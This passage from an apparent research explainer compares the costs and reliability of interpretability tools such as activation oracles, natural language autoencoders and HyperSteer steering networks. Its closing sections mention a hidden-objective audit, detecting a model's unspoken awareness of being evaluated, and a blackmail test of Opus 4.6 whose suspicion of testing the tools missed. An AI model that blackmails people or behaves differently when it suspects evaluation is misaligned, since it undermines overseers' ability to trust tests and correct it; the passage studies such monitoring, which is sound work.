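The best version of HyperSteer beat individually trained vectors on concepts it wasn't trained on. Much of its advantage came from adapting to each request. The version that uses only the description matched ReFT-r1 on the larger model and did worse on the smaller one. ReFT-r1's scores come from a different set of 500 concepts, but prompting scored about the same on both sets, so neither set seems much harder than the other.

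The unseen concepts came from the same source as the training ones, so the test provides little evidence about more complex instructions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training replies and also judged the results, and Sun and colleagues suspect it may favour text like its own.

The HyperSteer paper doesn't report the total training time, but it calculates the compute HyperSteer needs to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten concepts included in training. When HyperSteer was trained on all 16,000 concepts, it needed about 88 teraFLOP (trillion floating-point operations) per concept, compared with 666 for a ReFT-r1 vector. The total would be enough to train about 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors. Training HyperSteer to its best performance presumably takes more.

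The example texts cost up to $160 by the earlier estimate, probably more than the compute. HyperSteer would have to replace thousands of separate vectors to recover that cost. Each use also requires running a network nearly as large as the target model, whereas a finished steering vector only has to be added to the model's activations. Better steering is therefore a stronger reason to use HyperSteer than lower cost.

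### The four costs side by side

| | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Labels | New version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | $1,440 for the main training on Gemma 3 27B, one layer; unpublished for Claude | About 500 tokens per activation, plus searching the descriptions | None for training; some to check a grader | Seems to transfer between finetuned versions, but without careful tests |
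| Activation oracle | $25 for Qwen3-8B; $225 for Llama 3.3 70B | A short answer, plus trying different wordings | Existing datasets for training; a few known answers to choose a wording | Works on finetuned versions without retraining |
| Jacobian lens | GPU time unpublished; an estimated $15 for an 8-billion-parameter model | One matrix multiplication per layer, plus scoring the words | None for single-token words | Recompute the matrices |
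| HyperSteer | Training time unpublished; up to $160 for texts | One run of the network per request | Generated texts for the training concepts; none for a new concept | Retrain the network; reuse the texts |

None of this shows that a reader trained for one generation of models would work on the next, such as Gemma 4 after Gemma 3. At these prices, however, retraining most of the readers would cost much less than training a new suite of dictionaries. A reader may need some retraining even for a finetuned version of the same model. In the hidden-objective audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized the NLA from the altered model itself, although they trained it only on general text.

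### Checking a fluent answer

If a researcher accepts an oracle's answers without checking them, the $25 oracle costs less than the $200 of labels assumed for a single probe. But a wrong answer can be as fluent as a correct one, and *Activation Oracles* warns that its oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

Rewording the question is an easy first check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple wording changes moved their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", asking again with the options reversed, and averaging the results. This offsets any preference for the option named last, but an oracle can still give the same wrong answer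 both times.

An answer can also be correct without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any language model could after reading the text. Testing the oracle on secrets that never appear in the text avoids this problem, but a researcher studying an ordinary conversation cannot be sure that the answer didn't come from the text alone.

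Stronger checks on NLAs need other tools. To test whether NLAs detect a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a steering vector from two matched prompts, one describing a test and the other serving as a control. Adding the vector made more of the NLA descriptions mention evaluation, and subtracting it made fewer do so. The steering vector, built for this one question, helped to validate the more general NLAs.

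Researchers can sometimes use a reader to build an intervention that tests its own description. When an NLA description suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. For the Russian reply, the supporting evidence came from the training data, where the team found examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language.

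A reader can save money by narrowing a long list of questions to the few that need a probe. If a researcher puts 100 questions to the $25 oracle and trains $200 probes only for the five most worrying answers, the total is about $1,025, compared with $20,000 for 100 probes. If every answer needed its own probe, the researcher would save nothing, because they would pay for the reader as well as the probes.

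This works only if the oracle rarely misses a real problem, since nobody checks the other 95 answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put into words, and reports that finetuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. NLAs miss things too. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA descriptions of tokens next to that statement didn't mention the suspicion.
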